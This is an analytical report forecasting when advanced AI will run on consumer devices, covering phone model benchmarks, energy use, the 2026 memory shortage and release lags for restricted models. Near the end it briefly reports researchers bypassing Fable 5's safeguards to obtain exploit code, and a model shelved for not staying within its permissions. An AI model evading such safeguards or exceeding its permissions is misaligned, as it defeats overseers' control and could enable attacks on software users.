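The chip factor depends heavily on which chips they compared. The first was a workstation card with a 2019 data sheet, and the last was an Apple chip in a desktop computer, so the comparison spans more than two years of hardware and two kinds of machine. A laptop on battery power can't draw 171 watts. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured about 34 watts in a gaming laptop running a small model on battery.

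Dividing by energy instead of power attributes a much larger share of the improvement to chips. A chip that draws the same power but finishes in half the time uses half the energy, and newer chips are faster as well as more power-efficient. By this measure, efficiency rose 18-fold, with a factor of 5.9 from chips and 3.1 from models. The power measure is more relevant to a thin laptop that overheats, and the energy measure to battery life or an electricity bill.

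Saad-Falcon and colleagues also give a higher success rate, 88.7%, for sending each query to whichever local model answers it best. This is an upper limit, because reaching it would require knowing in advance which of more than 20 models would do best on each query. For a single model, gpt-oss-120b's 71.3% is the better figure. The main results also use only single questions without follow-ups, so they don't test long tasks.

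### What fits on a phone

A phone's operating system and other apps take up much of its memory. Ghorbani and Fattahi (2025), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, put the memory of mainstream phones at 2 to 6 gigabytes and say that top phones rarely have more than 10 available for an AI model. They set the practical limit at about 4 billion parameters. Their memory figures assume 8-bit storage, so 4-bit quantization would allow roughly twice as many parameters, though the model would run more slowly. Ehsani and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters on their Galaxy S25 Ultra, because larger ones tend to run out of memory or spill into the phone's much slower storage.

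Older phones reach their limit with smaller models. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) could not get a 4-billion-parameter model stored at 6 bits per parameter to finish an answer on an iPhone 14, although the model's parameters take up only about 3 gigabytes.

The models that phone makers build into their devices are modest. *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2026) describes on-device models as confined to simple tasks, such as adjusting the tone of a message or completing text. The two main examples, Apple Intelligence and Google's Gemini Nano, run on their makers' own closed software. Apple sends harder requests to its data centres through a service called Private Cloud Compute.

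Phone owners can also install an open-weight model themselves. Google's free AI Edge Gallery app runs Gemma 4 on Android phones and iPhones. According to The Decoder, the smaller version, E2B, needs a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory, and E4B needs at least 8. Many mainstream phones can therefore run E2B at most, and some makers cut the memory in new phones in 2026. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* reports that E2B uses less than 1.5 gigabytes on some phones, partly because the app leaves the model's lookup tables in storage until the model needs them.

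### Speed, heat and battery use

Ghorbani and Fattahi consider about 10 tokens per second fast enough for most apps. Recent top phones exceed that in Google's tests, which used the graphics unit for every device except the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer:

| Device | E2B, tokens written per second | E4B, tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra | 52 | 22 |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 56 | 25 |
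| Windows laptop (Intel Lunar Lake) | 48 | 25 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 | 3 |

In each test the model read 1,024 tokens and wrote 256. An iPhone running E4B writes 256 tokens in about ten seconds, which is too short for heat to slow it down. With longer use, the iPhone 16 Pro in Tummalapalli and colleagues' tests slowed down within three answers of 819 tokens each. If the iPhone 17 Pro also lost 40% of its speed, E4B would write 15 tokens per second, which is still fast enough for a chat. When Geyko and colleagues stopped training a model on an iPhone that had slowed down, the phone's speed returned within minutes.

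The paper by Guégain and Coignion has the most detailed energy figures. They ran small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on an iPhone 14 and a Google Pixel 8, measured how much charge each answer used, and ran the same models on a server. For an efficient model with 1 billion parameters on the iPhone, they estimate carbon emissions of 0.301 milligrams per token. Working backwards through their formula gives about 0.25 joules per token, or about 180,000 tokens on a full battery. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters used 132% more energy on average than the smaller ones, which would reduce the total to about 80,000 tokens.

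At that rate, a 500-token answer uses 0.6% of the battery, which few people would notice. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would use a quarter of the battery and take 13 minutes at 25 tokens per second. Newer phones probably do better. The Decoder reports Google's claim that Gemma 4 uses up to 60% less battery than the previous generation, but that is a maximum, and a typical user may save less.

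Compressing a model further doesn't reliably save energy. Guégain and Coignion found that 4-bit models used less energy per token than 6-bit ones, but 2-bit models didn't reliably use less than 4-bit ones and were about half as accurate. Ehsani and colleagues likewise found that a more elaborate 4-bit format saved memory but hardly any energy.

A server that answered one prompt at a time used more energy per token than either phone. When it handled 100 prompts together, its energy per token fell by about 80%, to about a third of what the phones used. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found similar results, with data-centre chips giving 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when they processed 64 queries at once.

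Guégain and Coignion also estimate that generating a token on a phone causes five to seven times the carbon emissions of generating one on a busy server. Manufacturing accounts for more than 80% of the phone's emissions per token. They spread the manufacturing emissions over the energy the battery can deliver in 1,000 charges, which assumes that people replace a phone when its battery wears out. For someone who would have bought a new phone sooner anyway, the additional emissions are much lower.

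### Whether a phone has matched GPT-4o

When Gemma 4 came out, a technology investor claimed that its E4B model could run on a phone and match GPT-4o, which had been OpenAI's leading model 23 months earlier, in May 2024. He cited four tests and a 450-fold reduction in size, from 1.8 trillion parameters to 4 billion.

Google's documents do not make this comparison. Google DeepMind's model card compares E4B only with other Gemma models. Of the four tests, it includes GPQA Diamond but not MATH or GSM8K, which test mathematics, or HumanEval, which tests programming. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page lists LM Arena ratings for the larger models but not for E4B.

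E4B scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in October 2024, so on that test a phone trails the frontier by about 18 months. The lag is longer on MMLU-Pro, where E4B scored 69%, still below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77%. A lag of 23 months is plausible for some skills, but probably too short for knowledge.

The size comparison is weaker. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, and E4B has 8 billion parameters if its lookup tables are included. Even if the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4o were right, the reduction would be 225-fold.

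E4B also reasoned through intermediate steps before answering in the tests, whereas GPT-4o answered directly. An iPhone would take more than three minutes to answer if the model generated 5,000 tokens of reasoning first. The phone version also stores its parameters at lower precision than the version Google presumably tested, which may lower its scores by a few points.

### Hardware's share of the gain

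Better hardware contributed almost nothing to the laptop's higher scores. Both of the best models of May 2026 would fit on the M3 Max laptop that Apple began selling in November 2023. Qwen3.6 27B could run on it at up to 27 tokens per second. The models would produce the same answers on that laptop as on an M5 Max, only more slowly.

Part of the rise in success rates in *Intelligence per Watt*, from 23.2% to 71.3%, came from chips with more memory. In 2023, the 4-bit version of Mixtral fit in its workstation card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but gpt-oss-120b needs 63 gigabytes. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B would have fit easily on the older card, and it answered 60.0% of the queries. So at least 37 of the 48 percentage points, or about three-quarters, came from better models.

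Memory matters more on phones. Apple's phones had 4 gigabytes in 2020, too little for E4B, so running a model this good on a phone took both twice the memory and years of work on small models. Most of the improvement still came from the models. Qwen3-4B, which fits on a recent phone, answered 49.6% of the queries in 2025, more than twice as many as the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral had answered on a workstation card.

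Better chips still affect how long people wait for a response and how soon the battery runs out. They will matter more for the quality of responses if small models stop improving, since phones would then need more memory to run better models.

### What still needs a data centre

Local models already handle much everyday use. In the *Intelligence per Watt* tests, the best local model matched or beat the reference answer on 88.9% of chat prompts but answered 64.9% of the reasoning questions correctly. Even with the best local model for each query, the success rate was above 93% in creative work and the humanities but about 60% in architecture and engineering.

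The Gemma 4 models show which skills suffer most when a model has to fit on a phone. They share a design and a maker, so differences between them come mostly from size:

| Model | File size (4 bits or less) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Tasks with tools (Tau2) | Long documents (MRCR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.6 gigabytes | 60% | 25% | 19% |
| E4B | 3.7 gigabytes | 69% | 42% | 25% |
| 26B A4B | 14 gigabytes | 83% | 68% | 44% |
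| 31B | 17 gigabytes | 85% | 77% | 66% |

E4B gets about four-fifths of the largest model's score on knowledge, but just over half on tasks that require tool use and less than two-fifths on long documents.

Personal assistants that read files, search the web and send messages rely on these weaker skills. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B in two such assistants and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. Rewriting the prompts for the smaller model recovered only about 5 of those points.

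Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, nevertheless argue that personal assistants should run on people's own devices. They think small models are already good enough for scheduling, structured summaries and calling other software, which they say make up most of an assistant's work. They concede that small models still fall well short in open-ended science, vaguely specified programming and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

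Speed is one argument for running AI models on phones, but a phone loses far more time by generating text slowly than it saves by avoiding network delays. An assistant may take 50 to 100 steps to finish a task, and each exchange with a data centre adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, for a total of 10 to 50 seconds. If each step requires 200 tokens, an iPhone running E4B at 25 tokens per second needs almost seven minutes for 50 steps. A data-centre model generating 90 tokens per second would finish in a little over two minutes, including the network delay. The case for on-device models is stronger for privacy and for places without a reliable connection.

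Tuning a local assistant can recover much of the lost accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system, OpenJarvis, in which a frontier model analyses a local assistant's failures and adjusts its prompts, tools, settings and parameters. The system keeps a change only if it improves results on examples held back for checking. After this tuning, local assistants matched or beat the best data-centre model on four of eight benchmarks and trailed it by 3.2 percentage points on average. The tuned assistant runs entirely on the user's device, but the tuning requires a frontier model in a data centre.

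## The memory shortage of 2026

From 2007 to 2025, the memory in Apple's phones doubled about every three years. In 2026 phone makers began to put less memory in some new models, because AI data centres were buying so much of it that its price had soared. By October, memory cost phone makers about 4.5 times as much as a year earlier, and the quarter that had just ended was the worst on record for phone shipments.

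### Competition for the same factories

Phones and computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds whatever the processor is working on, including the parameters of a running AI model, and NAND flash keeps files even when the power is off. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. AI data centres use a lot of DRAM, partly in the form of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor to supply it with data quickly.

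*Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, describes the competition for memory as a zero-sum game, because a silicon wafer used for an AI processor's memory can't also be used for a phone's. Memory makers shifted production towards data-centre products, which earn them higher margins. IDC expected the supply of DRAM to grow by only 16% in 2026, which is slow for the industry. By December 2026, multiyear contracts and AI orders took up about half of the memory makers' capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), a report on the firm's newest forecast.

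Data centres pay the higher prices too. TrendForce, a firm that tracks component prices, estimated in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory would make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to rise 50% in 2027, which implies that their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%.

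Phone makers are less able to pay higher memory prices. In December 2025, IDC put memory at 15% to 20% of the component cost of a mid-range phone and 10% to 15% for an expensive one. Memory costs had risen by about 350% by October 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the prices of other components stayed the same, that increase would raise the component cost of a mid-range phone by 53% to 70% and that of an expensive phone by 35% to 53%. Makers of expensive phones also have wider margins to absorb the increase. Other makers can charge more, fit less memory or stop making the phone, and the research firm Counterpoint found manufacturers doing all three, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

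### IDC's forecasts and the recorded fall

In November 2025, IDC expected phone shipments to fall by 0.9% in 2026. *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch* (Kundu, 2026) gives the November forecast as a range from 0.9% to 5.2%, but the larger figure appears to come from a pessimistic scenario that IDC added in December. Two months later, IDC's main forecast was for a decline more than twice as large as in that scenario.

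| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 | When the memory market eases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | down 0.9% | – | – | – |
| December 2025, two scenarios | down 2.9% or 5.2% | up 3–5% or 6–8% | – | possibly well into 2027 |
| February 2026 | down 12.9% | $523 | up 2% | prices stable by mid-2027 |
| May 2026 | down 13.9% | $550 | down 1.1% | 2028 |
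| August 2026 | down 16.7% | $581 | down 2.9% | prices rise until at least 2028 |
| December 2026 | down 14.0% | $586 | down 12.6% | second half of 2028 |

The February figures come from *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), and most of the August figures come from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026 as Memory Crisis* (IDC, 2026) attributes the decline to both the memory shortage and the war between the United States and Iran, which raised oil prices and transport costs.

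In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped 255.3 million phones, 22% fewer than a year earlier. *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces preliminary figures showing that Samsung and Apple together shipped 5% fewer phones, while all other makers together shipped 32% fewer. The other makers therefore account for 92% of the decline. Apple and Samsung sell more expensive phones and had secured memory supplies early.

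IDC's newest forecast for 2026 is less pessimistic than its August forecast, so after three forecasts that were too optimistic, the firm seems to have become too pessimistic. The improvement may be partly illusory. A phone counts as shipped when it leaves the manufacturer, and IDC reported in October that some makers had raised production because they expected components to be scarcer in 2027. If those phones don't sell, makers will ship fewer next year. Mediasat reports that retail sales during the autumn shopping festivals were down 22% in China and 30% in India.

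The outlook for 2027 has worsened more than the outlook for 2026. In February IDC's percentages implied about 1.14 billion phones for 2027, but in December it forecast 953 million. Both IDC and Counterpoint expect shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026, but Counterpoint is less pessimistic about the next two years. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, it expects 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's forecasts work out at 75 and 78.

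### Fewer cheap phones

Manufacturers shipped 171 million phones priced under $100 in 2025, about one in seven of all phones shipped. Popal and Jeronimo called this part of the market "permanently uneconomical" because they expected memory prices to stabilise without returning to their old level. By the second quarter of 2026, shipments in this price range had already fallen by almost 60%.

The shortage also affects somewhat better phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million drop expected for the whole market, so shipments of phones at $200 and above would rise slightly. Some of the phones in that higher group will be the same models at new prices, since a 12% increase puts a $180 phone above $200.

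The disappearance of cheap phones also distorts the average price. IDC's figures imply that the average will rise 50%, from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the shift towards expensive phones would raise the overall average to about $586 even if prices within each group stayed at their 2025 level. Buyers who want the same kind of phone as before therefore face an increase of less than 50%, though those with only $80 to spend may find no phone they can afford.

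Xiaomi, a Chinese maker with many cheap models, shows how a company can adapt to this. Its shipments fell 29% in the third quarter, but its average price rose 40% to a record $222, according to the Russian news report *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов* (72news.ru, 2026), so its phone revenue must have stayed about the same.

Poor countries lose the most from the shortage. Nearly 60% of the phones shipped in Africa in 2025 cost less than $150, according to IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026). IDC forecast that shipments in the Middle East and Africa would fall 20.6% in 2026, and later raised that to 23%. It now expects a further fall of 20.1% in 2027, compared with 3% in the United States. The two falls together would leave shipments in the region 38% below their 2025 level.

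Phone ownership won't fall nearly that much, because people can keep the phone they have or buy a used one. The shortage most affects people who don't own a smartphone yet. IDC thought some buyers might even go back to basic phones without apps. GSMA's hypothetical $30 smartphone, which could have brought many people online, has become much harder to make.

### Laptops, graphics cards and consoles

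Forecasts for PCs have also worsened. In November 2025 IDC expected shipments to fall 2.4% in 2026, and a month later its pessimistic scenario was a fall of 8.9%. It now forecasts a fall of 13.9% in 2026 and a further 11.2% in 2027, which would bring shipments to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. According to Mediasat, IDC expects the average PC in the last quarter of 2026 to cost 35% more than a year earlier, or 28% more counting only PCs sold to consumers.

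Some stock made with cheaper memory was still on sale at the end of the year. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that shoppers could find laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500, and that IDC thought the holiday season might be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop so cheaply.

The shortage raises the price of graphics cards, which have their own memory, and of the computers they go into. Kundu reports that prices of graphics cards, solid-state drives and hard disks had risen by February, but does not say by how much. Nintendo was widely expected to raise the price of its Switch 2 console, and Sony was reportedly thinking of delaying the next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029. IDC had predicted that small assemblers and people who build their own gaming computers would suffer most, since large manufacturers have stocks of memory and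 more leverage with suppliers.

A device can get worse even if its price stays the same. In February, IDC gave the example of a phone that had 12 gigabytes of memory and 256 of storage a year earlier, and whose successor might have 8 and 128 at the same price. It expected PC makers to make similar cuts. IDC had also predicted that even the most expensive phones of 2026 would stay at 12 gigabytes of memory instead of moving to 16.

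### How long it may last

In February IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027. It now expects no relief for phone and PC makers before the second half of 2028, even though new factories are due to open that year. According to IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026), a Chinese news report, this is because some supply contracts already run to 2030 or 2031, memory makers serve AI customers first, and IDC does not expect AI spending to collapse soon.

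Gangwar mentions unnamed industry sources who think the shortage could last even longer, until 2029 or 2030. In September, Gerry Chen of the memory-module maker Team Group expected the shortage to get worse in 2027, according to Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*. Team Group sells memory, so it benefits when customers expect prices to rise and buy early.

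TrendForce expects the shortage to end sooner. It forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The 2027 increases compound to between 8% and 31%. In a newer forecast, summarised in 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026), TrendForce expects DRAM prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if spending on servers slows early.

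The shortage of flash memory may already be easing. In October, TrendForce expected flash prices to rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By late November, it considered the flash market oversupplied and expected prices to start falling by the second quarter of 2027, as 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports.

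The DRAM shortage also shows signs of easing. Memory costs rose by a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by roughly 50% to 100% in each of the preceding quarters. Some Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, though North American companies bought most of the memory this freed up. But slower increases don't make phones cheaper. After a rise of 350%, prices would have to fall by 78% to return to their starting level.

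Memory prices have fallen sharply after earlier shortages. DRAM prices more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, then fell by more than half by the end of 2019. In 2022 and 2023 demand for phones and PCs slumped, and memory makers reported heavy losses and cut production. The cycle arises because factories take years to build. When prices are high, several makers expand at once, and their new capacity tends to arrive together, sometimes after demand has weakened.

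IDC argued that this shortage was different because memory makers might be moving capacity away from consumer devices permanently. Long contracts make a sudden collapse in prices less likely. But if AI companies slow their spending, memory makers will have new factories to fill and a strong incentive to sell to phone makers again. The industry's history makes a large fall in prices likely at some point, but it doesn't help much in predicting when.

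### Local models and online access

The shortage holds back local models more than online ones, because a local model has to fit in the device's memory. A phone with its memory cut from 12 gigabytes to 8 could still run Google's Gemma 4 E4B, but not a much larger model.

For someone who buys a new phone, the delay may be fairly short. If phone memory stays flat from 2025 to 2028, phones will have missed one doubling and will hold models half as large as they would have under the old trend. Developers can make up for that by shrinking models. Alibaba went from 235 billion parameters to 35 billion at the same score, which amounts to halving the size every three to four months. That is a single example, but even at a third of that pace, developers would make up a missed doubling in about ten months.

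Most people will have to wait longer to own a phone that can run such a model. A 25% fall in shipments would lengthen a four-year replacement cycle to 5.3 years if the number of phones in use stayed the same. A feature that every new phone has from the first day would then reach half of all phones in 2.7 years instead of two. Makers are also cutting memory to hold prices down, so many new phones won't be able to run the better local models.

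Online chatbots still work on old phones, so the shortage delays online access mainly for people waiting to buy their first smartphone. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users while phone shipments were falling. The memory that phone makers couldn't afford went largely to data centres, including those that run chatbots.

The shortage also makes online answers more expensive to produce than they would otherwise be. If cloud companies' memory costs rose 4.5-fold, as phone makers' did, and memory is now 47% of their capital spending, the same equipment would have cost 37% less at the old memory prices. That means the shortage raised its cost by almost 60%. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so a single 60% increase would reduce a fivefold fall to about a threefold one in that year. The effect would be smaller in practice, because most answers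 come from equipment the companies already owned.

### Lessons for forecasting

In December 2025, IDC's analysts correctly identified the cause of the shortage but greatly underestimated its effect on phones. In their pessimistic scenario, the average phone price rose by 6% to 8% and shipments fell by 5.2%. The latest estimates for 2026 are a price rise of 28.7% and a fall in shipments of 14%. The analysts underestimated the price rise by a factor of about four and the fall in shipments by a factor of less than three, which suggests that they mainly misjudged the cost of memory rather than how buyers would react to higher prices. Forecasters who understand how a market works can still be far off if one important price is hard to predict.

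The forecasts for 2027 also moved in one direction, from growth of 2% to a fall of 12.6%. When a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction, the next revision will probably go that way too. But this is only a weak guide, since IDC's forecast for 2026 also moved in one direction until August and then reversed. Counterpoint expects a fall only half as large in 2027, so any estimate for that year should have a wide range.

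Price trends in consumer hardware can reverse quickly. Memory prices rose 4.5-fold in about a year. If memory had been getting cheaper as steadily as computing on graphics cards, halving in price every 2.46 years, that increase would have undone more than five years of progress. Forecasters could not have foreseen the reversal from a long record of falling prices, because that record came from a period when phone and PC makers were the memory industry's most important customers.

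The shortage also complicates the argument that computing progress will bring advanced AI to everyone's devices. In Kurzweil's model, more spending on computing leads to better and cheaper computers. That may be right over a decade or two, since the memory makers' profits will pay for new factories and research. But within a year or two, factories can't expand much, and extra spending on AI raises the price of the parts that consumer devices need. Rapid progress in data centres can therefore come with several years in which phones and laptops get more expensive or have less memory. A forecast of when people will run advanced AI on their own devices should allow for such years, rather than assume that more AI spending will make consumer hardware improve faster.

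## Claude Mythos and the date of wide availability

Parts shortages can delay the spread of AI to people's own devices, and so can developers' decisions to restrict access to their models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used the same skill. Nine weeks after the announcement, the public could use a model of the same class for almost everything except hacking and biology.

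### Nine weeks from partners to the public

The first users were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview itself to everyone. It hoped to release other models of that class once it had safeguards against their most dangerous uses, and it wanted to test those safeguards on a weaker model first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 and conceded that the new model fell short of Mythos Preview.

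On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the hacking safeguards, and only Glasswing partners received it. Anthropic said it is about as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better.

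Fable 5 was available for three days. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone. It then trained a classifier against the technique, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

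| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | over 50 organisations |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | the public (Fable 5), Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| June 12 | export controls take effect | no customers |
| June 26 | the government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | some US organisations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | the public |
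| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | the public (Fable 5.1), vetted partners (Mythos 5.1) |
| October 6 | Anthropic widens its programme for security professionals | those who qualify, in three tiers |

The release lag was 63 days to the first public release and 85 days to the lasting one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also puts the lag at less than three months. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so the lag from first outside use was somewhat longer.

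For hacking, the lag has not yet ended. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September version of Mythos was still limited to vetted partners, and in October, 182 days after the first announcement, security professionals still had to apply for full access. But the lag is very short if any company's model counts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, is on par with it on a range of hacking benchmarks.

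Price also limited public access. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens and Fable 5 costs $50, so the price of a long answer of 20,000 tokens fell from $2.50 to $1. Subscription plans included Fable 5 for short introductory periods, after which subscribers had to pay for their usage. By October, Anthropic counted Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among its most capable models. Both belong to product lines it had priced below the Mythos class. In September, Artificial Analysis scored them at 58 and 56 on its index, compared with 53 for Fable 5.1.

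### Why safety decisions don't follow a trend

Hardware prices reflect thousands of engineering decisions at competing companies, so one bad product hardly changes the trend. A release date, however, depends on a few people's judgement, and one new fact can change it overnight. The export controls on Fable 5, for example, followed from a single report. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes them as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so nobody could have predicted them from past data.

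The size of the threat doesn't reliably predict the decision either. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but if it is right about the tests, the government withdrew one model over an ability that people could get from several others.

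Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In September OpenAI began offering its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to the public in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. That model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

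An average of these models' release lags would be too short, because it would have to leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, whose lag hasn't ended. More capable models may also have longer lags, since developers have more reason to hold them back. Competition tends to shorten lags, and so do safeguards that let a company release most of a model's abilities while withholding a few. There are too few cases to estimate the net effect. A forecast should therefore treat the release lag as a range and include some chance that the public never gets a given model.

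### Whether an open-weight model has caught up

Two Chinese companies claimed to have matched Fable 5 within six weeks. Moonshot AI shipped Kimi K3 on July 16, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days later. In *Open-weights AI models have become good enough*, the programmer senko describes having both models and Fable 5 build a web app from the same specification. The results were very similar, but senko stopped short of calling the models equals.

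Independent tests are less favourable. Kimi K3's lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index puts it level with the best models of February or March, and so slightly behind Mythos Preview. Hacking results depend on the test. By Z.ai's own figures, its GLM-5.3 matches leading American models at finding known flaws but is well behind Mythos 5 at building working attacks. By early October, no open-weight model had clearly matched Mythos Preview, although some had come close.

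Even a clear match would have been of little use to someone with an ordinary computer. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes, or 44 times the memory of an RTX 5090.

### Pateder's forecast for a laptop

Saagar Pateder forecast in June 2026, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, that by early 2029 an open-weight model at Fable 5's level would run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as an ordinary MacBook Air.

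He uses scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to track three groups of models over time: frontier models, the best open-weight models and the best models that fit on a laptop. He then estimates when the smaller models will reach Fable 5's score. He repeats this for several levels of capability and for the amounts of memory in computers priced from $1,000 to $5,000. He puts the lag between frontier and open-weight models at about four months and assumes that a given sum will buy no more memory in 2029 than in 2026. He calls that assumption conservative, though the memory shortage has made it less so.

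The early-2029 date is for equal benchmark scores. Pateder expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months, which moves the date to between mid-2029 and early 2030.

Pateder's date can also be checked against the size of the models. Suppose that the first open-weight model to match Fable 5 appears in October 2026 and is as large as Kimi K3. A 16-gigabyte laptop with 12 gigabytes to spare can hold about 22 billion parameters at 4 bits, so developers would have to shrink the model by a factor of 127, or seven halvings. To finish by January 2029, they would have to halve it about every four months. Alibaba's models shrank slightly faster than that between July 2025 and April 2026, so Pateder is in effect assuming that a pace seen once, over nine months, will last for another 27 months.

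It may not last, because better training can't entirely make up for a small model's limited capacity to store facts. A small model can look things up online, but then it needs an internet connection. Knowledge will probably reach laptops later than reasoning or programming skill.

Two other forecasters split the path to wide availability into steps. The blogger solresol estimates that frontier capabilities take 4 to 8 months to reach open-weight models, 10 to 20 more to reach a consumer graphics card and another 12 to reach an ordinary office PC. For Fable 5, the total of 26 to 40 months gives a date between August 2028 and October 2029. solresol settles on September to November 2029, around the end of that range, and admits to a poor record as a forecaster.

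Ahmad Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 about 18 months after his talk, so around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by three to eight months, so models on the card would be 21 to 26 months behind the frontier.

Both forecast longer lags than the roughly 12 months by which models that run on a gaming card have recently trailed the frontier. The increasing size of open-weight models could justify the longer lags. The open-weight model that matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 had 235 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 12 times as many. Shrinking a model by another factor of 12 takes 11 to 14 months at Alibaba's pace.

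### A forecast from the stages

The lags can be combined into a forecast for each meaning of "widely available". Let D be the date of the first demonstration, R the release lag and L the local lag for a stated device. Then

$$\text{online} = D + R, \qquad \text{own device} = D + L$$

$$\text{in use} = \text{the later of } \begin{cases} \text{the date when free chatbots reach this level} \\ \text{the date when most people use a chatbot} \end{cases}$$

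Adding up every lag would count some months twice. The local lag already includes the open-weight lag. The release lag overlaps with both, since other developers keep working while the first one withholds its model. However, these developers may need the model's answers for distillation, so the low values below start the local lag in April 2026 and the high values start it in July. The adoption lag overlaps with all the others, because people can get used to chatbots before the chatbots reach Mythos Preview's level.

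| Meaning of "widely available" | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use it online, except for hacking and most biology | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Anyone can run it on a 32-gigabyte gaming card | February 2027 | August 2031 |
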